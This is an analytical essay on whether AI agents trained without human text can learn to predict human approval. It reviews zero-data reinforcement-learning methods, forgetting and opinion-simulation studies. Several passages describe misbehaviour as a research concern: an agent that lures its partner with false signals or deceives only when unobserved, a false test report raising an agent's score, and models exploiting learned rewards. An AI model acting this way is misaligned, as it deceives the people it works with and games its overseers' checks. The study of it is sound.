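Predicting what people do is different from predicting what they approve of. A chess player who leaves her queen undefended may see the mistake a second later and give the move a very low rating. Maia is better at predicting the mistake, but a strong self-play engine might be better at predicting the rating. Tests based on moves could therefore underestimate how well a self-play agent would predict ratings in a game where everyone wants to win.

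The same tests could overestimate how well an agent trained without human data would predict ratings elsewhere. Across these studies, such agents do worst when people's behaviour depends on something other than the score. They were better than a human-trained network at predicting who would win a professional Go game, and only slightly worse at predicting professional moves. They were clearly worse at predicting amateurs' mistakes, clashed with people over which way to walk round a kitchen, and missed a preference for tomatoes altogether. The studies use different measures, so this pattern is rough. Objections to a false test report would be among the harder things for these agents to predict, because the report may raise the agent's score.

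These agents were also very narrow, and most of them had no reason to model people because they never encountered any. Christiano's view doesn't require such an agent to predict people well before it has seen human judgements, so the agents' failures in *Overcooked* or Diplomacy don't refute him. The failures also don't establish that the agents failed for lack of text, because Maia learned to predict chess players without any text, by training on human games, which Leela didn't have.

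### The missing experiment

A better test would start with a capable agent trained from scratch, and count how many human comparisons it needs in order to predict ratings as accurately as a pretrained language model. If *n* is the smallest number of labels with which a system reaches a given accuracy, say 70%, the quantity of interest is

$$R = \frac{n_{\text{agent}}}{n_{\text{language model}}}$$

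If the language model needs 200 labels and the agent needs 400, *R* is 2 and pretraining saves little. If the agent needs 20,000 instead, *R* is 100.

A small version could use a kitchen like the one in *Overcooked*, with a signal light that tells the other cook when soup is ready. An agent could gain by switching the light on early, for example to lure the other cook away from an ingredient the agent wants. People would compare recordings of different games and say which cook behaved better. Some pairs would differ only in how fast the cook worked, and others in whether it blocked its partner, took their ingredients or gave a false signal. An agent that has mastered the kitchen should easily predict verdicts about speed, but the views differ on whether it would also predict verdicts about false signals.

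Comparing only two systems would leave too many explanations open, so the experiment needs at least four starting points:

- a network with random weights, to show how many labels the task takes with no preparation;
- the agent trained from scratch, saved at several stages of its training;
- a network trained to imitate human players, which has data about people but no text;
- a language model pretrained on human text, with enough practice in the kitchen to match the finished agent's score.

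If the imitator needed as few labels as the language model, any human data would work as well as text. If the agent needed as many labels as the random network, its kitchen skills would not have helped it predict people's ratings. Training the language model with a "zero data" method would not make it a substitute for the agent, because those methods start from a pretrained model.

Each system would train on 100 comparisons, then 200, and so on, doubling up to 12,800. The researchers would keep another 4,000 for testing, enough to measure an accuracy of 70% to within about 1.4 percentage points. At least two people should judge each test pair, so that nobody mistakes disagreement between raters for a failure of the predictor. If each comparison took a minute, labeling the training data would require about 213 hours of work, which a university laboratory could easily manage.

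The format of the recordings could bias the result, because the agent receives positions on a grid while the language model receives text. If a person wrote the descriptions, a phrase such as "tricks her partner" would reveal the verdict. A program should therefore write them, using only what happened, such as "the light came on at step 40; the pot contained one onion". The language model's predictions would then depend on what it has learned about such behaviour rather than on the describer's opinion. The researchers could also check that both the agent and the language model can answer factual questions about the recordings before testing their predictions.

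Christiano's view implies that *R* for false signals should be fairly close to 1 by the time the agent gives them on purpose, whereas *R* should still be large if human text is what matters. A harder version of the test would leave false signals out of the training comparisons and check whether what the agent learns from labels about blocking and stealing carries over to them. Testing Byrnes's concern would require another stage, in which the agent goes back to cooking after learning to predict the verdicts, and researchers watch whether it stops giving false signals or gives them only when its partner can't check the pot.

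Some of the data and methods needed to study this already exist. Participants in Strouse and colleagues' study stated a preference between two agent partners after every second game, giving up to 1,140 human judgements of agent behaviour. That is more than the 700 comparisons used for a simulated robot task, though probably few of the partners did anything a person would call dishonest. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) applies a related idea to predicting actions, starting from optimal behaviour so that a model of human players needs less data.

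A kitchen experiment would still test only an agent that knows nothing but kitchens. An agent that had learned engineering, trade or computer security from scratch might have acquired concepts that make human objections easier to learn, or much stranger concepts that make them harder to learn. Researchers would have to repeat the count as such agents appeared, while the agents were still too weak to cause serious harm.

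## What reinforcement learning and synthetic data still take from human text

In 2025, researchers published several language-model training methods that have "zero" in their names or are described as needing no data. Each starts from a pretrained model, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, so none is the general-purpose version of AlphaGo Zero that a test of the ordering claim needs. "Zero" also means something different in each.

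### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped that step in *DeepSeek-R1*. They suspected that imitating human solutions would stop a model from finding better ways to reason, so they applied outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to a base model from their company, DeepSeek. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where "zero" refers to the missing solutions.

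The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books. The questions for reinforcement learning also drew heavily on material written by people, including mathematics exams, programming contests and real bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for presenting the reasoning and answer in the requested format.

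The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared each answer's reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and four of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so after normalization each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from them.

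Reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on the model it starts from. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest. If it had that chance on every problem, 16 attempts at a problem would include at least one right answer 93% of the time. A network with random weights would produce random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would have a one in 10¹⁵ chance of writing a particular three-token answer, and it would also have to get the layout right. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem because even a game of random moves has a winner.

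Guo and colleagues explain their success similarly. They say the pretraining text contained so much mathematics, code and written reasoning that the base model could already produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's.

The model's writing also showed traces of its pretraining, in habits that the reward didn't require. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining text, and one intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait."

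### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also removed the human-written questions. They started from pretrained Qwen and Llama models and had each model write its own programming tasks. The "zero" means that this stage of training uses no outside tasks or answers.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might reverse a list and double every number, turning [1, 2, 3] into [6, 4, 2]. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples. Software that runs Python code checks that the task works and that the answer is right.

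The model also gets a reward for setting tasks of a useful difficulty. It attempts each task several times, and if it succeeds in a share *s* of the attempts, the reward for setting the task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the model solves one time in four gets a reward of 0.75, while one that it never solves gets zero. The method therefore requires a model that can already write working programs and solve some of the tasks.

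Training on these coding tasks also improved mathematics scores. The average rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code. Across coding and mathematics, the method beat earlier "zero" models trained on human-selected questions by an average of 1.8 points.

The gains depended on the starting model. Code-specialised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. This doesn't show that pretraining was responsible, because a larger network may learn more from any kind of practice. The two 7-billion-parameter models are a better comparison because they differ in earlier training but not in size. In mathematics, the code-specialised one started 3.6 points behind the general one and finished 0.7 ahead. So even with no human tasks, earlier training on human-written code affected how much the model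 gained.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they called an "uh-oh moment". The reward covered only the tasks, the answers and their format, so it did not penalize such thoughts.

### Language Self-Play

Software can't check whether a letter of condolence is tactful the way it can check a program. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried self-play on ordinary requests of this open-ended kind. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The model both writes the requests and answers them.

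A reward model scores the answers. In the basic version, the requester's reward is the negative of the average score, so the requester learns to write requests that the answerer handles badly. This version is called LSP-Zero because the game is zero-sum.

Self-play sometimes degenerated. With one reward model, the answerer learned to reply to most requests in Python, which got high scores but plainly didn't help. The researchers therefore added a second score by asking the original Llama model to grade each exchange out of seven. One of the seven points depended on whether the user would probably like the response's form and style. The method thus needs a rating predictor before it starts, so its success can't show that self-play teaches a model to predict ratings.

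GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. The original model wins a third of comparisons against itself, because ties are common. The full method won 40.6%, the basic version 40.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing collection of requests 40.9%. The requests the model wrote for itself were therefore about as useful as the collected ones. "Data-free" means only that nobody had to collect requests for this stage.

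| System | Starting weights | Who sets the tasks | What gives the reward | What "zero" refers to | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random | The rules of Go and a copy of itself | Winning the game | No human games | Beat the AlphaGo version that defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Base model trained on web pages and e-books | Exams, contests, bug reports and puzzles | A program that checks answers and layout | No worked solutions first | AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% |
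| Absolute Zero | Pretrained Qwen and Llama models | The model | Software that runs Python | No outside tasks or answers | Mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points |
| Language Self-Play | Instruction-trained Llama model | The model | A reward model and the original Llama model | A zero-sum game, in the basic version | Won 40.6% against the original model |

Each of the three language-model methods removes one kind of human contribution from the last stage of training. The model keeps what it learned about people in earlier stages, unless reinforcement learning damages that knowledge.

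### What synthetic data passes on

Synthetic data could, in principle, replace human text in pretraining. Whether it still contains information about people depends on how it was made.

Suppose a developer asks a language model for an algebra problem and it writes, "Priya lent Tom £30. He has paid back £12 and is avoiding her calls. How much does he still owe?" A model trained on this problem can learn to subtract 12 from 30, and also that people avoid those they owe money to. If a simple program had printed "30 − 12 = ?" instead, the model would learn only the subtraction. A model trained on a large collection of problems like Priya's would learn much of what people have written about debts and broken promises, even if no person wrote any of the sentences.

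How much a model can learn about people from synthetic data depends more on what the data contains than on whether a language model helped make it. DeepSeek's researchers needed test cases for programming problems, so they had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generate inputs such as long random strings. A model trained on those strings would learn practically nothing about people, even though a language model wrote the program that generated them.

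The same team also made synthetic ratings. They wanted people to find DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, helpful as well as good at mathematics. To train a reward model for helpfulness, they had DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot built on the same base model, choose the better of two answers. They ran each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. This produced 66,000 comparisons without human votes.

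A reward model trained on these comparisons learns DeepSeek-V3's estimate of what people want, which comes from human text and from the chatbot's later training. It can also learn DeepSeek-V3's mistakes. Guo and colleagues kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length to limit how much the reward model would learn from any bias DeepSeek-V3 had towards long answers.

The synthetic ratings seem to have taught the model something that outcome-based rewards didn't. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, an early version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.1%. More reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the score only to 55.8%. The last stage of training, which added general requests and the learned rewards, raised it from 62.1% to 87.6%. The researchers used those rewards only for the last 400 steps because they found that longer training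 with them could lead the model to exploit them.

Synthetic text can also get into training by accident. Guo and colleagues didn't deliberately include any in their base model's pretraining data, but they found that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they think the base model may have picked up knowledge from those answers. It makes little difference to the ordering claim whether a model learns about an angry tenant from the tenant's own post or from a chatbot's summary of it.

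Programs, games and simulators can supply data with much less human information. A program can generate unlimited sums, mazes or sequences of matching brackets. A network trained only on these might become good at following rules and keeping track of details, but it couldn't learn that tenants resent losing their deposits, because nothing in the data depends on it. The data may still contain traces of its makers. DeepSeek's logic training included puzzles like the Zebra puzzle, in which the solver works out which neighbour owns which pet. A model could learn from such puzzles that people keep pets, but not how they would feel if someone took one.

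Such data could help with the comparison suggested earlier, between two networks that program equally well, only one of which learned from ordinary writing. But a network that started with only program-made data might never learn to program that well, because it would have to produce some working programs before it could learn anything from the rewards.

### How much training is reinforcement learning

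If reinforcement learning used nearly all the computing power, or compute, that goes into training a model, the human text might seem to have become unimportant. Developers publish little about the split, but the training settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero are enough to calculate an upper limit. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. The researchers capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the cap, the total would have been

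$$512 \times (8{,}200 \times 32{,}768 + 2{,}200 \times 65{,}536) \approx 211 \text{ billion tokens}$$

This is 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining. Each token takes more compute in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate it before training on it, and a reference copy of the model has to process it too. By the usual rules of thumb, each token takes about ten operations per parameter instead of six, which raises the limit to about 2.4% of the pretraining compute. The actual share of compute is probably lower, since most answers would have stopped before the cap. The share of machine time could be higher, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently.

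DeepSeek-R1-Zero dates from January 2025, so the limit can't be applied to the largest models of late 2026. DeepSeek had not yet used much reinforcement learning on software engineering, where checking each attempt takes a long time. Leading developers may well devote a much larger share of training to reinforcement learning now.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't give a share either. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates the model's intelligence, while reinforcement learning, like prompting, draws out abilities that are already there.

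His main evidence is log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A recent model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, was the first to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

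*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fits a trend to the figures. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. So at OpenAI, at least, pretraining has recently been improving faster than before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning is replacing it.

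The figures are much weaker evidence of what models know about people, because OpenAI measured them on its own code. A model could get much better at predicting code without learning anything new about tenants and landlords.

They also leave out a large part of what reinforcement learning does. Pachocki accepts that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their log-perplexity. At a rate of 0.022 a year, log-perplexity would have fallen by only about 0.06 between GPT-4's release and early 2026, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. Training after pretraining may therefore account for much of OpenAI's progress in those years. This would fit Pachocki's view if pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training greatly improves how well the model uses it.

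### Why compute doesn't show where knowledge came from

Even an exact compute share wouldn't show how much a model depends on human text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers each received two pass-or-fail rewards, so the rewards carried at most 10.6 million bits of information in total, or about 1.3 megabytes. If each pretraining token carried just one bit that the model couldn't already predict, pretraining supplied about 1.4 million times as much information. Making every answer ten times longer would raise the compute of reinforcement learning at least tenfold without adding any reward information.

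Counting bits has limits, because a small amount of information can greatly change what a system can do. The rise in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score came from those few bits, and AlphaGo Zero learned superhuman Go from the rules, its own search and the results of its games. Still, the count makes it implausible that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned much about people's opinions from its rewards, especially since they depended only on whether answers were correct and properly formatted.

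The name of a training stage is also an unreliable guide to how much human information it involves. Reinforcement learning may involve a lot if the agent talks to users or reads web pages while it trains, and pretraining on mazes and sums may involve almost none. A developer could use 95% of a model's compute for reinforcement learning in programming, and the model could still have learned nearly everything about human approval from the other 5%.

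### Attempts to build general agents without human data

Two new companies want to rely much less on human text. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Four of its six new "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

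The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* gives Silver's goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". His agents would learn by trial and error using world models, as in his proposal with Sutton. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026), a profile in a Brazilian business magazine, describes the plan as AlphaZero's approach on a much larger scale. It noted in April that Silver's company had no established commercial product. Reports about the company in 2026 mostly cover its funding, staff and computers, so they don't yet add evidence about rating prediction.

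Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author on the "Era of Experience" essay, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want agents to keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us". Sequoia is an investment firm that reportedly also led Ineffable's funding round. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is far more complex than any simulator and an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, an agent would have to spend a lot of time in the real world, where it would meet people and might learn about reactions that no programmer would have thought to simulate.

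It isn't clear that either company would produce an agent free of human text. The Decoder contrasts Silver's approach with training "primarily" on internet text, and Exame describes a system that doesn't depend on large human-made datasets. Both descriptions allow for some human text. Customers will also want to tell an agent what to do in ordinary language, and in the "Era of Experience" proposal, users report how satisfied they are. The easiest way to make an agent understand them would be to give it a pretrained language model, which would also give it access to much of the information about people that the model contains.

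### Which systems test the dependence on human text

To test whether this early skill depends on human text, researchers need an agent whose training never used any, even indirectly. That rules out pretrained weights, training data from a language model, and rewards from a model pretrained on text. The agent also has to be capable enough to consider plans that people would object to. Researchers then have to show it human judgements and measure how quickly it learns to predict them.

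DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Absolute Zero and Language Self-Play all fail the first requirement, however much reinforcement learning they use. AlphaGo Zero and the self-play agents in *Overcooked* meet it, but they are too narrow to consider the kind of plan at issue. The simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 come closest to a full test, because their reward predictor learned to predict real human judgements without any text. Those judgements were only about how a robot moved.

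If a reasoning model predicts ratings well after heavy reinforcement learning, its knowledge of people has survived that training. This wouldn't show that an agent could have acquired the same knowledge from reinforcement learning alone.

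## What reinforcement learning does to a language model's rating prediction

Reinforcement learning on programming tasks scored by software could change how well a language model predicts people's ratings of a plan. The model could lose some of what it knows about people, or keep that knowledge but show less of it in its answers. Its predictions could also improve, because it has learned to think a question through before answering.

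A model's answers get worse whether its knowledge is lost or only hidden. Developers can tell which has happened by asking for the same information in another form, or by training a simple readout on a few hundred human ratings. If the accuracy comes back, the knowledge was still there. The difference matters for the ordering claim because developers can still use hidden knowledge, whereas a model that had lost it would be in much the same position as an agent trained from scratch.

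### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The standard objective for reinforcement learning on language models is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is the formula Stiennon and colleagues used for their summariser, averaged over the answers *y* that the model now writes. Here *r* can be any reward, not just a reward model's score. The divergence, D_KL, is the average of ln(π/π₀), which is zero for an unchanged model.

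The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The best trade-off is a model that answers correctly about 40% of the time when β is 1, and 99.98% of the time when β is 0.1. In both cases, the correct answers keep the same proportions relative to one another. If the starting model wrote correct answers in plain English three times as often as in shorthand, the new model does too.

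Setting β to zero removes the penalty for departing from the original model, so the objective no longer favours that model's relative probabilities for different outputs. Every model that is always right gets the same score, whether it writes as the original did or in a code people can't read. Training still starts from the original model and changes it in small steps, so the trained model may stay close to it anyway.

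Several recent methods drop the penalty. DAPO removes it, according to *BFS-PO* (2026). *iGRPO* (2026) compared several small values of β, found little difference, and used zero because that makes training simpler and less resource-intensive. In *AGPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 30.1% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt without the penalty and 28.5% with β at 0.001. These tests measured mathematics, so they can't show whether the penalty preserved anything else.

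Even a strong penalty would protect rating prediction only indirectly, because it compares the two models on the training tasks. If those tasks are all programming, the penalty discourages changes in how the model writes programs but doesn't directly discourage changes in how it judges, for example, a landlord who keeps a deposit.

### How much a model forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured forgetting without the penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, making dozens of versions for each subject. Some versions learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers it has been shown, and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for success. They then tested every version on six abilities the original model already had, including general knowledge, common sense and programming.

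The versions trained by reinforcement learning scored nearly as well as before on the older abilities, while those that had learned the new subject equally well by imitation had lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from imitation came with large losses elsewhere.

How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far its answers to the new task had diverged from the starting model's, regardless of the training method. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a smaller experiment. In that experiment, a network first learned to recognise digits and clothes, then trained only on telling even digits from odd.

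The digit experiment also shows why reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4. Suppose the network starts by answering "4" 30% of the time, "8" 10% of the time, and an odd digit otherwise. If training only removes the wrong answers, "4" rises to 75% and "8" to 25%, which keeps the ratio of three to one. Reinforcement learning tends to end up near these percentages because it trains the network on its own answers. Imitation moves the network towards whichever labels someone chose. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels as close as possible to the network's original answers, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

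Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in both Llama and Qwen models. They too attribute the advantage to learning from the model's own answers, not to the divergence penalty.

These results suggest that a model's knowledge of people may survive reinforcement learning, but the experiments were small. If forgetting increases as a model diverges from its original state, a long run that changes the model a lot should cause more forgetting. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, while *AGPO* reports a noticeable decline after hundreds of steps without the penalty. *APO* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that handle images as well as text. Without the penalty, a model did better on a visual mathematics test at most points in training but worse on general tests, and the paper attributes the worse results to forgetting.

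None of the six older abilities was rating prediction, either. A model could still correctly name the largest planet after it had become worse at predicting human ratings. Evidence about ratings has to come from other experiments.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model directly to predict ratings. They show the model two answers, let it write out its reasoning, and reward it if it picks the one already marked as better. Because one answer is already marked, the model's choice can be checked, like the answer to an arithmetic problem.

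In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges. The judges learned to list criteria, write their own answer for comparison, and check their first verdict. They outperformed OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and, on some tests, the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

*RM-R1* (2025) gives results by subject, which help show what reasoning improves. Its best judge, with 32 billion parameters, scored 91.8 out of 100 on mathematics, compared with 59.8 for Nemotron-340B-Reward, an ordinary reward model more than ten times its size. On everyday chat, the two models scored 74.2 and 71.2.

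The same project trained some judges from ordinary Qwen chatbots and others from Qwen models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Chat, ordinary start | Chat, reasoning start | Mathematics, ordinary start | Mathematics, reasoning start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 66.6 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 83.9 |
| 14 billion | 75.6 | 71.8 | 75.4 | 90.5 |
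| 32 billion | 75.3 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 91.8 |

At every model size, the reasoning start raised the mathematics score by 12 to 17 points and lowered the chat score by one to four. The extra reasoning seems to have helped the judges find mistakes without helping them predict what people like. Mathematics was also a weak subject for the ordinary reward models in *RewardBench 2*, so scores had more room to improve.

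Developers have since applied the method to subjects in which human opinion matters more. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a judge that reads two responses by an AI agent, writes a line of reasoning, marks whether each response leaks private information, and rates its preference from −2 to +2. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning to match people's labels, and report that it learned privacy norms that carry over to new requests. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) applies similar training to stories, partly with human preferences. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have still done little with reasoning judges for agents. Yet in the cases that worry Christiano and Byrnes, a rater would need to judge an agent's actions.

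These judges show that reinforcement learning can improve rating prediction when it rewards the model for predicting ratings. Rewarding a model for passing software tests doesn't directly train it to do this.

### Predicting how people differ

People often disagree about what deserves a high rating, so a good predictor should capture how opinion divides. Simulation studies test a similar ability by having a model answer a survey or make a choice as people would, then comparing the results with real people's answers or choices.

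Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 collections of human answers, from political surveys to moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models on them. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. If people split 70–30 and a model predicts 60–40, the distance is 0.1. The score compares this with a guess that every option is equally popular:

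$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{model's distance from people}}{\text{equal guess's distance from people}}\right)$$

In the example, a 50–50 guess is 0.2 away from people's answers, so the model scores 50. Hu and colleagues average the denominator over each collection, because it would be zero for a question on which people split equally.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and letting it reason first lowered its score slightly, to 39.5. More reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0, but asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning poorly matches the quick rules of thumb people use. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that reasoning didn't consistently improve how well two Qwen models matched survey answers. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter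 and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of reasoning for predicting political opinions.

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, had mixed effects in *SimBench*. It raised the score of the largest Qwen2.5 model from 13.3 to 27.6. Across 13 pairs of models, it raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss on the most divisive questions. Even the best models often did worse than the equal guess on manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies, and which jokes people find funny.

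Other studies favour base models more clearly. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the person's actual response.

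Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. But the gap has grown. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

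Greater confidence may explain part of the gap, because the logarithmic penalty is large for confident mistakes. It can't be the only cause, because Binz and colleagues found that models name the most likely response less often after post-training than before, and a change in confidence alone wouldn't affect that.

Another cause is that post-training favours behaviour that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games such as bargaining and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The base models were better at anticipating that people in long games hold grudges and return favours.

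The result reversed when the players had no shared history. On games played once, post-trained models won about four comparisons for every one they lost, and on choices between lotteries they won about two for every one they lost. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to people behaving more as textbooks recommend in simple settings.

A bias towards behaviour that people endorse makes a model worse at simulating people, but it might help the model predict their ratings. Shapira and colleagues recorded only people's choices, as did the chess studies, so a post-trained model's wrong prediction of a choice might have been a correct prediction of the rating.

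### Knowing an opinion and acting it out

How closely a model's answers match survey results also depends on how it is asked. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer 100 opinion questions while playing people of various ages, incomes and political parties. The combined answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When they asked the model once for the percentages, without role-playing, the distance was 0.22.

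The role-playing failed mainly because the answers varied too little. The model gave the same answer in all 50 repeated tests for 57% of the combinations of person and question. Each description fitted thousands of people, who wouldn't all agree, even though each of them would repeat their own answer. The model also chose 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

Jang and colleagues measured the problem at each stage of training in OLMo-2, a language model whose developers released a version from every stage. They asked it to produce answers in set proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. The average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after training on preferences, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. All three later stages increased the error, and reinforcement learning increased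 it the least. The effect also appeared in a Mistral model whose developers report no post-training other than supervised fine-tuning.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found the same split in three pairs of base and post-trained models. Using 59 questions about the economy, they had the models act as a survey participant and, separately, estimate the survey's response percentages. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, post-training raised the error from 0.274 to 0.427 when the model acted as a participant, but lowered it from 0.223 to 0.185 when the model estimated the percentages. Post-training also improved the estimates of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but made little difference to the smallest pair. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, estimated the percentages with an error of 0.142.

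Newer models don't seem to be better at simulating people. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol played 640 people and answered questions on eight issues. Its answers differed from the real population's by 31 percentage points on average, about the same as the 30-point difference for the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

These results suggest that post-training hides what a model knows about opinion rather than erasing it. If the knowledge were gone, asking for percentages wouldn't bring it back, let alone produce better estimates than the base model's. Christiano's agent also needs something closer to these estimates than to an imitation of its overseer.

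### Why the two sets of results can both be right

The judges and the simulators are tested differently. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 prefer answer A to answer B. A judge that always picks A is right 70% of the time, which is the best any predictor can do. A simulator that always picks A is 0.3 away from the real split because it leaves out the 30 people who prefer B. The habit of settling on one answer therefore makes the simulator much less accurate without lowering the judge's score.

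The rewards also differ. Developers rewarded the reasoning judges for agreeing with a known preference, while ordinary post-training mostly rewards helpful or correct answers. Binz and colleagues found that further training can improve simulation when the training data suits it. Centaur, a Llama model trained to predict people's responses in psychology experiments, improved by 0.28 standard deviations at predicting responses in experiments it hadn't seen, about twice the decline they measured for reasoning models.

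Many of the judges' gains also came from questions with a right answer. If one of two proofs contains an error, a model that finds it can predict the preferred proof without knowing much about the person choosing. Hu and colleagues found that, across eight models, *SimBench* scores correlated more strongly with scores on a test of broad academic knowledge (0.94) than with scores on competition mathematics (0.48). Eight models are too few to be sure, but training that improves only mathematics may do little for predicting opinion.

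Overconfidence would still be a problem for an agent that relies on its forecasts to decide when to stop and ask. Hu and colleagues found that post-trained models' stated percentages were much more accurate than the probabilities the models assigned to their one-word answers, so developers would do better to have the agent state a percentage.

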